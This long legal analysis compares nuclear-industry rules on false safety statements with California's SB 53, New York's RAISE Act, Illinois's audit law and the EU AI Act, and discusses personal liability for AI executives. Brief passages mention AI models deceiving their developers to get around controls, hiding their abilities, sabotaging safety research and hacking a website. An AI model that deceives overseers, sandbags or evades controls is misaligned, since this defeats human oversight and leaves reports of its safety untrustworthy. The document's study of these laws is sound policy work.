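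A statement has to meet both conditions, so sincerity alone is no defence. Suppose an executive announces that a model passed every safety test because a colleague said so in passing, but two tests had failed and nobody checked. The executive was honest but probably not reasonable. California's standard is therefore close to negligence. It is more lenient than the accuracy rule (50.9) and stricter than the deliberate misconduct rule (50.5). The Virginia Electric and Power Company was liable for its statements about North Anna even though it believed them. Under California's test, it could have argued that its belief was reasonable.

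The exception was a late concession. The amendments that added it also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

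The bans cover statements made to anyone, including in interviews, blog posts and letters to state offices. But a company does not violate them by saying nothing, and SB 53 has no general requirement of completeness, only a list of what a developer must publish. When a large developer releases a new model, for example, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A summary that left out a bad result might be misleading or fail to meet this requirement, but the developer may not have to disclose a bad result from a test outside the framework.

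SB 53 also has no general duty to correct a statement that later proves wrong. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and "may" amend the report if it learns more. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

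### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's amendment replaced the Act's original ban on false statements with California's. The National Law Review described the original as covering both false statements and misleading omissions, but only in the Act's own documents and only when the developer acted "knowingly". The new wording, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also covers careless statements and statements outside those documents, but it no longer mentions omissions. A developer that knowingly leaves something out of a required document now breaks the ban only if what remains is misleading.

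The amendment also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As in California, only large frontier developers face these fines.

New York also differs from California by giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and by setting up a new office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can write rules that require more reporting, so it could add some of what the statute lacks, such as a duty to send corrections.

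### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act contains the same ban and good-faith exception. Its maximum fines match New York's, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois is the only US state that requires outside audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor any material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially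 complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

The audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the safety framework, the published reports and the ban on false statements. An auditor could so compare a company's public claims with its internal test results, much as supervisors at San Onofre eventually compared the fire-watch logs with the door records. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may redact the copy of the audit report it gives to state officials. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. A developer that fails to get an audit can be fined, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

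California and New York both considered mandatory audits and dropped them. An earlier version of California's bill would have required annual audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy influence from industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

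A bill introduced in New York in July 2026 would restore it. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would require the auditor to report whether any of the developer's statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with the audit's findings. State officials could inspect the unredacted report, and from 2029 developers could use only state-accredited auditors. The bill went to a committee the day it was introduced.

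Without audits, the states depend heavily on insiders to report violations. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway. Other employees don't have these protections but can rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

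### The European Union: answers to regulators

The EU AI Act of 2024 has two main provisions on false information. Article 99 covers companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority, or to one of the bodies that certify AI products, in reply to a request. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (For small companies it is whichever is lower.)

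Article 101 is more relevant to frontier developers because it covers providers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request.

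The Commission's request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. If a lawyer answers for a company, the company remains fully responsible for the contents. These requests resemble the NRC's formal questions under 10 CFR 50.54(f), except that the Act does not require answers under oath. Because the Act covers "incomplete" answers, a company can't avoid liability by sending only its favourable test results when the Commission has asked for all of them.

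But Article 101's ban on false information applies only when the Commission has asked for information. A provider must keep its model's technical documentation up to date, but normally has to give it to the Commission's AI Office only on request. Providers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A provider may not have to disclose a problem that has caused no incident if the Commission does not know enough to ask about it.

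### How the laws compare with the accuracy rule

| | Accuracy rule (50.9) | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Applicants and licensees | Frontier developers, but only large ones face fines | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models (Art. 101); companies that answer national authorities (Art. 99) |
| Statements to whom | The NRC, plus required records | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Regulators, when they ask |
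| State of mind | None needed | Good-faith, reasonable statements exempt | As California | As California | Intent or negligence (Art. 101); none specified, but it affects the fine (Art. 99) |
| Materiality | Information a reasonable NRC reviewer should consider | "Materially", undefined | As California | As California | No threshold stated |
| Omissions | Covered by "complete" | Covered if they make a statement misleading or a required document deficient | As California | As California | Covered by "incomplete" |
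| Records | Required records must be accurate | Redacted text kept for five years | As California | As California, plus the full audit report | Technical documentation |
| Duty to update | Two working days for information identified as significant | 30 days for framework changes; 15 days for incidents | 30 days; 72 hours | 30 days; 72 hours | Documentation kept current; serious incidents reported without undue delay |
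| Maximum fine | $372,240 per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million (Art. 101); 1% or €7.5 million (Art. 99) |

The nuclear accuracy rule covers internal records, and the three states' laws have no real equivalent. A forged log at a nuclear plant breaks the rule even if it is never sent outside the plant. If an engineer at an AI company alters an internal test result, the state laws apply only if the false result affects something the company says, publishes or submits, or if the alteration breaks the company's own safety framework.

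The state laws also do not define "material". The NRC's test works because its staff have particular decisions to make, such as whether a plant may restart. No state official has to approve an AI model before its release, so it is unclear whose decision a false statement must be capable of influencing to count as material. A court might ask what would matter to a reasonable customer, investor or state official, and the answer could differ for each.

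### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 arose within weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but said it was taking a precautionary approach, according to Fortune (2026).

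The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

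OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards applied only if a model had both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. According to OpenAI, the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

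Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

SB 53 allows a fine if OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, regardless of whether its statements about compliance were true. The good-faith exception covers only statements. If the framework required the safeguards and OpenAI left them out, an honest misreading of the framework would therefore not be a defence under the text, though it might reduce the fine.

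The exception could help OpenAI defend its spokesperson's statement that it was "confident in our compliance". If the statement was wrong, the exception would apply only if OpenAI had believed it on reasonable grounds. Calvin's objection matters because ambiguous wording makes such a belief easier to justify. But OpenAI wrote that wording, so a court might be less sympathetic if the company relied on its ambiguity.

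OpenAI was free to clarify its framework in the safety report, but if the explanation there materially changed the framework, SB 53 required the company to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

The claim about autonomy is harder to call false. It resembles the consultant's opinion at North Anna, for which the company was not liable because the consultant sincerely held it and had investigated properly. OpenAI also disclosed that its tests were substitutes, so readers could judge how much weight to give them. The Midas Project's point about the earlier model makes OpenAI's conclusion less obvious, but it doesn't prove that the new model had long-range autonomy. The underlying disagreement was about what OpenAI should do when it could not be sure.

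The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No lawsuit seems to have followed. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove several violations to reach that amount.

### Public statements and free speech

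Nuclear licensees make most of their safety claims to the NRC, while AI developers make most of theirs to the public. This difference matters in the United States because the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, including some false speech.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The main opinion rejected the idea that a statement loses constitutional protection just because it is false. But it treated lies to government officials differently, and cited section 1001, the statute that prosecutors used against the Davis-Besse defendants. A strict duty of accuracy would therefore be much easier to defend for developers' statements to a regulator than for their statements to the public.

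States can also ban misleading advertising, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It is unclear when a safety claim counts as commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question.

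A developer's announcement that its new model passed its safety tests resembles Nike's statements, because it describes the developer's own conduct and may attract customers. An essay by the developer's chief executive about whether AI could cause a catastrophe looks more like political debate. SB 53 could apply to both if the essay discusses risk from the developer's own models.

The good-faith exception makes the law easier to defend. In libel cases about matters of public concern, the Supreme Court does not let states impose liability without some fault, such as negligence. Libel law is only an analogy, but it suggests that a state would face a serious constitutional challenge if it applied 50.9's standard to public statements and fined companies for reasonable errors.

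Companies could challenge the duty to publish a safety framework on different grounds, because it compels them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, blocked part of a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to take positions on a disputed subject. California could answer that test results and security practices are more factual than a definition of hate speech. Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. The comparison helps the states because courts have long accepted securities disclosure.

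### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

AI developers also choose most of the standards they must meet under the state laws. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must address, including how the company sets danger thresholds, but the company decides where to set them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically asks a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

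Nuclear companies write many of their own documents too, including the safety analysis for a plant. But the NRC reviews that analysis before it grants a licence, and the company can then make only limited changes without approval. If the analysis requires a pump to deliver 400 gallons a minute, the company can't lower the figure to 350 as soon as the pump fails a test.

An AI developer has much more freedom to do the equivalent. Under SB 53 it may change its framework at any time if it publishes material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change several weeks later. Its release report would still have to summarise what it had done to fulfil the framework, so observers might notice the change sooner. Having to justify changes publicly may also deter some of them by exposing the company to criticism.

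The larger problem is that specific promises are riskier than vague ones. Anyone with the results can check whether a company kept a promise to run a named test and stop at a named score, but almost nothing the company does would make a promise to "take appropriate measures" false. A law that punishes only broken promises and false claims about them therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. New York tries to counter this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The bill to restore audits there would have the auditor identify where a framework needs to be clearer.

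### No licence to lose

The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence or order a plant to shut down, but the American state laws contain no comparable power. New York will forbid large frontier developers to develop, deploy or operate a model there without filing a disclosure statement, and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. These statements identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but they do not describe the safety of its models, and the models do not need state approval. In New York, the penalty for leaving false information in the statement is $1,000 a day.

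The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $2.3 million an hour, would earn California's maximum fine in 26 minutes. A fine of 3% of turnover under Article 101 of the EU AI Act would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue.

Besides imposing fines, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is the closest any of these laws comes to the NRC's power to shut down a reactor, though the provider does not need a licence.

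The fines also apply to companies, not to the employees who made or approved the statements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other laws in place, however, so a false safety claim could still lead to a consumer deception or securities fraud case.

### Whether federal law could override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state statute, so the states' laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

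In 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper (2026), it would require the federal government to license independent organisations to audit large frontier developers. The draft has no legal force, and its effect on the state laws would depend on the wording of any final version.

All three states already have a process that lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The ban on false statements is a separate part of each law, so federal incident-reporting rules alone would not obviously replace it.

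### The case for a stricter duty

The strongest argument for a stricter duty is that outsiders know very little about what happens inside AI companies. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and still depends on what licensees tell it. California has no inspectors at AI developers. If its officials can rely only on published summaries, it is even more important that those summaries be complete.

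A stricter duty could also cover errors that a company discovers later, like the slide that David Geisen put off correcting at Davis-Besse. Suppose an AI developer reports that its model gives no significant help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Two months later, its staff find a way of questioning the model that gets such help. The original statement was reasonable, nobody has been hurt, and none of the three jurisdictions clearly requires the company to correct it. The NRC's accuracy rule would give a licensee two working days to report a comparable discovery after recognising its significance.

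A stricter standard would also give companies a reason to check their claims, which was the licensing board's argument for fining innocent errors in the North Anna case. The good-faith exception preserves some of this incentive by requiring companies to be reasonable. But outsiders may struggle to tell how carefully a company checked, especially if it kept few records.

### The case against it

The NRC mostly applies its rule to verifiable facts, such as how often a diesel generator started. Many claims about AI models are harder to verify. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, partly because there was no definitive test for it. Holding a company liable whenever later research contradicted its assessment would penalize it for the immaturity of the science.

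Companies might also respond by saying less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that even the existing ban on false statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is plausible because the law requires only certain disclosures, and much of what the public knows comes from interviews, research papers and blog posts that no law requires. A stricter rule would strengthen this incentive, though there is no good evidence yet on whether companies have said less since January 2026.

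The NRC can also soften its rule in ways that a state attorney general cannot. Its technical staff can grade violations, close most minor cases without a fine and overlook errors that a company corrects promptly. An attorney general can decline to sue, and a court can reduce a fine, but neither is set up to handle a steady flow of small corrections from engineers.

These objections are much stronger against a strict duty for public statements than against one for what companies tell regulators. Private answers to an agency raise fewer free-speech problems, and a company can't stay silent if the agency has the power to demand a reply. A regulator can also ask narrower questions that have correct answers, such as which tests a company ran and what the scores were, even when experts disagree about what the scores mean. The EU already applies a negligence standard to such answers. The American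 states' arrangement is weaker. Their officials receive regular summaries, but the bans on false statements apply the same standard to those summaries as to a remark in an interview.

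## Holding individual staff of AI companies to account for false safety claims

The state AI laws fine a company for a false safety claim but do not penalise the employee who wrote it or the executive who approved it. Older laws against fraud and deception apply to those people too, but only if the claim went to the federal government, helped to raise money or misled consumers. In 2026 members of Congress proposed prison terms for some AI executives, mostly for conduct other than lying.

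### Whom the AI laws bind

The California, New York and Illinois bans on false statements apply to developers, not their employees. The EU AI Act's fines also apply to companies.

Illinois comes closest to naming a responsible person, because it will require the lead auditor of a developer's safety practices to sign the audit report. But the auditor works for an outside firm, and audits start in 2028, a year after the state's ban on false statements takes effect, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. No executive at the developer has to sign anything comparable.

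### Lying to the federal government

Prosecutors used Section 1001, the federal false-statements law, against David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko over Davis-Besse. The law covers anyone who knowingly and willfully lies about a material fact in a federal matter, so it could apply to staff of AI companies even without a licence or an AI statute.

AI companies, however, make most of their safety claims to the public. A false statement in a blog post, or in a report to a California state office, would not normally fall under section 1001, though an employee who repeated it to a federal investigator could be committing a crime.

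Employees may soon have more occasions to make statements covered by Section 1001, which also applies to congressional investigations. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's prediction that his party would issue so many subpoenas that someone would have to "plant new forests". An executive who lies in reply to a subpoena could face prosecution even if Congress never passes an AI law.

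### Defrauding investors and customers

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through a material falsehood, an intent to defraud, and the use of electronic communications such as email. Securities fraud requires a material falsehood or half-truth in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, including shares in a private company. The speaker must generally know that the statement is false or misleading, though in civil cases most courts also accept recklessness.

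The case of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, shows how much individual liability for false claims depends on whether they deceived investors. The company's unreliable tests endangered patients, but in January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the charges that concerned patients. A judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

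Prosecutors have applied fraud laws to individuals' claims about AI. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors were doing it by hand. Regulators sometimes charge only the company, however. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2024 case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI.

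It can also be hard to decide who is responsible for a document with several authors. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only a person or company with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under the main securities-fraud rule, so an engineer who drafts a paragraph for her employer's report does not make the statement. But in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Court held that someone who knowingly sends another person's falsehood to investors can be liable for taking part in the fraud. The SEC can also charge people who knowingly or recklessly help others commit fraud.

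If a company falsely claimed to have finished a safety test only to calm its critics, prosecutors would struggle to show whose money it was trying to get. They would have a much better case if the company repeated the claim in a funding round. According to Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), companies now produce safety frameworks, incident reports and submissions on catastrophic risk alongside their investor presentations and marketing, and may face claims under the laws governing each set of documents if the two conflict. An employee who worked on two conflicting documents would find it hard to deny noticing the conflict.

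### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Courts hold an individual liable if she took part in the practice or had the authority to control it. To make her pay, the FTC must generally also show that she knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. The NRC's deliberate misconduct rule, 50.5, covers only actual knowledge, not recklessness or deliberate avoidance.

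In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a breach exposed data on about 2.5 million people. The agency alleged that Drizly had lacked the safeguards it claimed to have. If Rellas runs another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, the order requires him to make sure that it has a security programme. One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming him personally.

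The FTC has less power to make offenders pay. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of getting refunds directly from a court. A first offender who broke no specific FTC rule may therefore at first face only an order about future conduct.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The inquiry had begun that summer. A senior official said in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that it covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The next day, Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

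Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies subpoenas, as an agency spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* repeats an Axios report, from an unnamed source, that the agency wants some marketing materials and documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and plans to seek testimony from top executives. The marketing materials matter because a deception case needs a misleading claim, and an incident such as a model hacking a website is not a claim about the model's safety. None of these reports indicates that the FTC is treating an executive as a target. But false testimony could expose an executive to prosecution even if the company's original claims were lawful.

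| Law | Who must receive or be affected by the false claim | State of mind | What a person could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | A federal agency, or Congress in an investigation | Knowing and willful | Prison |
| Wire and securities fraud | People whose money the speaker wants | Intent to defraud for a crime; recklessness can be enough in a civil case | Prison, fines, a ban from running public companies |
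| FTC Act | Consumers | None for an order; knowledge, reckless indifference or deliberate ignorance for payment | An order about future conduct, sometimes repayment |

### Proposals for personal duties

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required a senior officer of each covered AI developer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. An early version would have treated a false statement as perjury. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, removed the perjury penalty after opponents objected, and the governor vetoed the bill.

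Later bills have required less of developers' executives. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would forbid a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report it publishes with a new model. The developer itself would pay the fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this adds little, since a company can hardly make a statement in good faith when it knows the statement is inaccurate.

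Under the FRONTIER Act, only people outside the AI company must sign certifications. A lead auditor certifies the yearly audit. For the very largest developers, a partner at a federally licensed verification organisation also certifies that the organisation's assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill's fines for false statements do not apply to these verification organisations, but one that lied could lose its licence.

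The bill would still increase personal liability indirectly. Developers would have to send regular summaries of their risks to a new official in the Commerce Department, and verification organisations would send their assessments there too. An employee or partner who knowingly made a false statement in one of these documents could be prosecuted under section 1001. But the bill would also override the state laws on risk disclosure. California can now punish a company for a careless public claim, but under the bill such a claim might break no AI law.

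Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July with four cosponsors from both parties. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* mostly welcomes the bill but criticises it for giving the government no power to demand documents and for dropping the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft.

The FRONTIER Act does include prison, but for a different offence. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who willfully broke the order or directed others to do so could get up to ten years.

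Two other bills would also punish dangerous conduct rather than false claims:

- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally liable if they had reason to know that their AI agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Its sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. Murphy said that it would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.
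- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would allow up to 20 years in prison for certain company decision-makers who recklessly violated it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* expects strong opposition from business-friendly Democrats and Republicans allied with Trump.

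OpenAI and Anthropic have backed rules that apply to companies. OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for mass-casualty events, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. One way a developer can qualify is by letting a federal agency evaluate its models and certifying to the state's attorney general that it has done so. The bill's text on the Illinois General Assembly's website forbids false statements and material omissions in the certification, but the certification comes from the developer rather than a named officer. Anthropic shared its own draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's requirements that developers publish safety plans, undergo outside evaluation and protect whistleblowers, but mentions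 no personal liability. Hawley objects to letting companies help write the rules at all, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

President Trump is the main obstacle to all the federal proposals. In September he said that the government already had adequate powers to regulate and prosecute technology companies (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). By the end of the month, separate Senate talks on a duty to take reasonable precautions had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The new Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

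### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

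The accord sets no penalty for a company or a director. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an undemanding auditor or method.

The board committee could still help hold individual directors to account through company law. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no real attempt to monitor a central risk or who consciously ignored warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court allowed such a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no committee for food safety. An AI company that sets up a safety committee avoids that failure, but the committee's minutes will also record which warnings its members received, and shareholders could use them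 as evidence if the members ignored those warnings.

### A false report under a rule like 50.5

Suppose an AI company promises in its safety framework to finish a test before it releases a new model. The test has 200 tasks and measures whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The run crashes after 120 tasks, and the company releases the model on 5 March. In its published report, the company says it "completed the test before release". A former employee later provides the result files, which show that the company ran the last 80 tasks on 9 March.

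Assume for now that Congress has copied 50.5 for AI, with an AI regulator in place of the NRC, and that the company had to send the regulator its report. The files prove that the report was false. The error was also material, because a reasonable regulator would want to know that 40% of a weapons test was unfinished, even if the last 80 tasks turned out reassuring. But the files do not prove that any particular person knew about the gap when the report went out.

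The engineer who ran the test knew that it had crashed. If she recorded and reported 120 finished tasks, she did nothing wrong. If she told her manager that all 200 were done, she broke the rule at that moment, because 50.5 covers false information that someone gives to the company as well as to the regulator. Or she might have read the published report, noticed the error and said nothing. The rule does not generally require people to volunteer information, but it covers deliberate omissions. If a company procedure required staff to report errors before publication, and she knowingly ignored it, the regulator could argue that her silence helped cause the violation.

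The manager is at the greatest risk of being held to account. Suppose the document's edit history shows that he replaced the engineer's "120 of 200 tasks completed, remainder to follow" with "completed". That would be strong evidence against him, but he might say that a colleague had told him the remaining tasks had finished overnight. Investigators would look for that colleague, for messages about the crash and for records of when the manager opened the results. A message such as "we can't miss the launch over this" would make his explanation much harder to believe.

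The executive who signed the report would probably escape liability if she had asked whether the test was finished and the manager had said yes. Her signature shows only that she approved the text, which doesn't prove she knew it was false. A weekly summary in her inbox that listed the test as incomplete would be better evidence of knowledge, particularly if she had replied to it. If she suspected a problem and told staff not to send her the results, a criminal jury might treat that as knowledge in a section 1001 case, but 50.5 would not cover it. Directors often face stricter expectations. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Canadian government guidance that directors and officers cannot avoid liability by claiming not to know what their corporation was doing.

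The outside evaluator counts as a contractor, so the rule would cover her too. She is not liable if the company showed her only a summary and she accurately described what she had reviewed. If she had the raw files, counted 120 results and still told the company in writing that the test was complete, she broke the rule.

| Person | Evidence that would help to prove knowledge | Explanation that would clear them |
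|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A message in which she claimed 200 finished tasks after the crash | She reported the true number |
| Manager | His edit to her draft, and messages about the crash | Someone told him that the test had since finished |
| Executive | A summary of the gap that she had read or answered | She asked, and staff misled her |
| Outside evaluator | Her own notes or count from the raw files | She saw only a summary and said so |

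### Where the rule fails without a requirement or a licence

No AI regulator has these powers, so most of the case would fail. The first half of 50.5 applies to people who cause a company to violate a binding requirement. California does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking the promise to finish the test could be a violation, and the state could fine the company. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing before release", an engineer who left the test unfinished might not have caused any violation.

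The second half punishes false information that is material to the NRC. Since no US agency decides whether a company may release an AI model, a court would have to work out whose decision the 80 missing tasks could have influenced. Congress could partly solve this by requiring developers to file their reports with an agency that has the power to halt a model.

The NRC's usual sanction, a ban from licensed work, would also be unavailable, because AI developers do not need a licence to build a model. Congress could instead let a regulator bar someone from signing safety reports or running safety tests at a large developer. This would be milder than a nuclear ban, since the manager could still work in AI, but it would at least stop him from editing the next report.

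### Objections and replies

Personal liability might fall mostly on junior staff, because engineers leave detailed written records while executives can give instructions in conversation. At Davis-Besse, juries convicted an engineer and an engineering manager, and no senior executive stood trial. Requiring a named officer to certify safety claims would make someone more senior partly responsible. But the officer would probably ask subordinates to sign for their own sections first, much as FirstEnergy did with its green sheets, and this could shift liability back to them. A regulator could counter this by investigating whoever had the authority to change the text or delay the release before investigating the person who ran the test.

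Some researchers may fear being punished for results that later prove wrong. Experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. A rule limited to knowing falsehoods would not punish an honest judgement that a model was safe. It would apply most clearly to plain facts, such as the date a company finished a test. A company could still mislead people with accurate facts, for example by reporting only its easiest tests, so the rule would also have to cover deliberate omissions.

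Personal penalties might also drive away the staff companies most need for safety work. A researcher who worries about prosecution could move from safety testing to a job that involves no safety claims, perhaps at the same company and for the same pay. Nobody has measured how many would do so. Protecting people who report errors quickly would probably help. *Congress moves at tech pace* cites aviation's leniency towards prompt reports as a model. It also warns that under the FRONTIER Act employees could lose their jobs for reporting an incident to the government. Adding personal penalties without fixing this would leave honest employees worse off.

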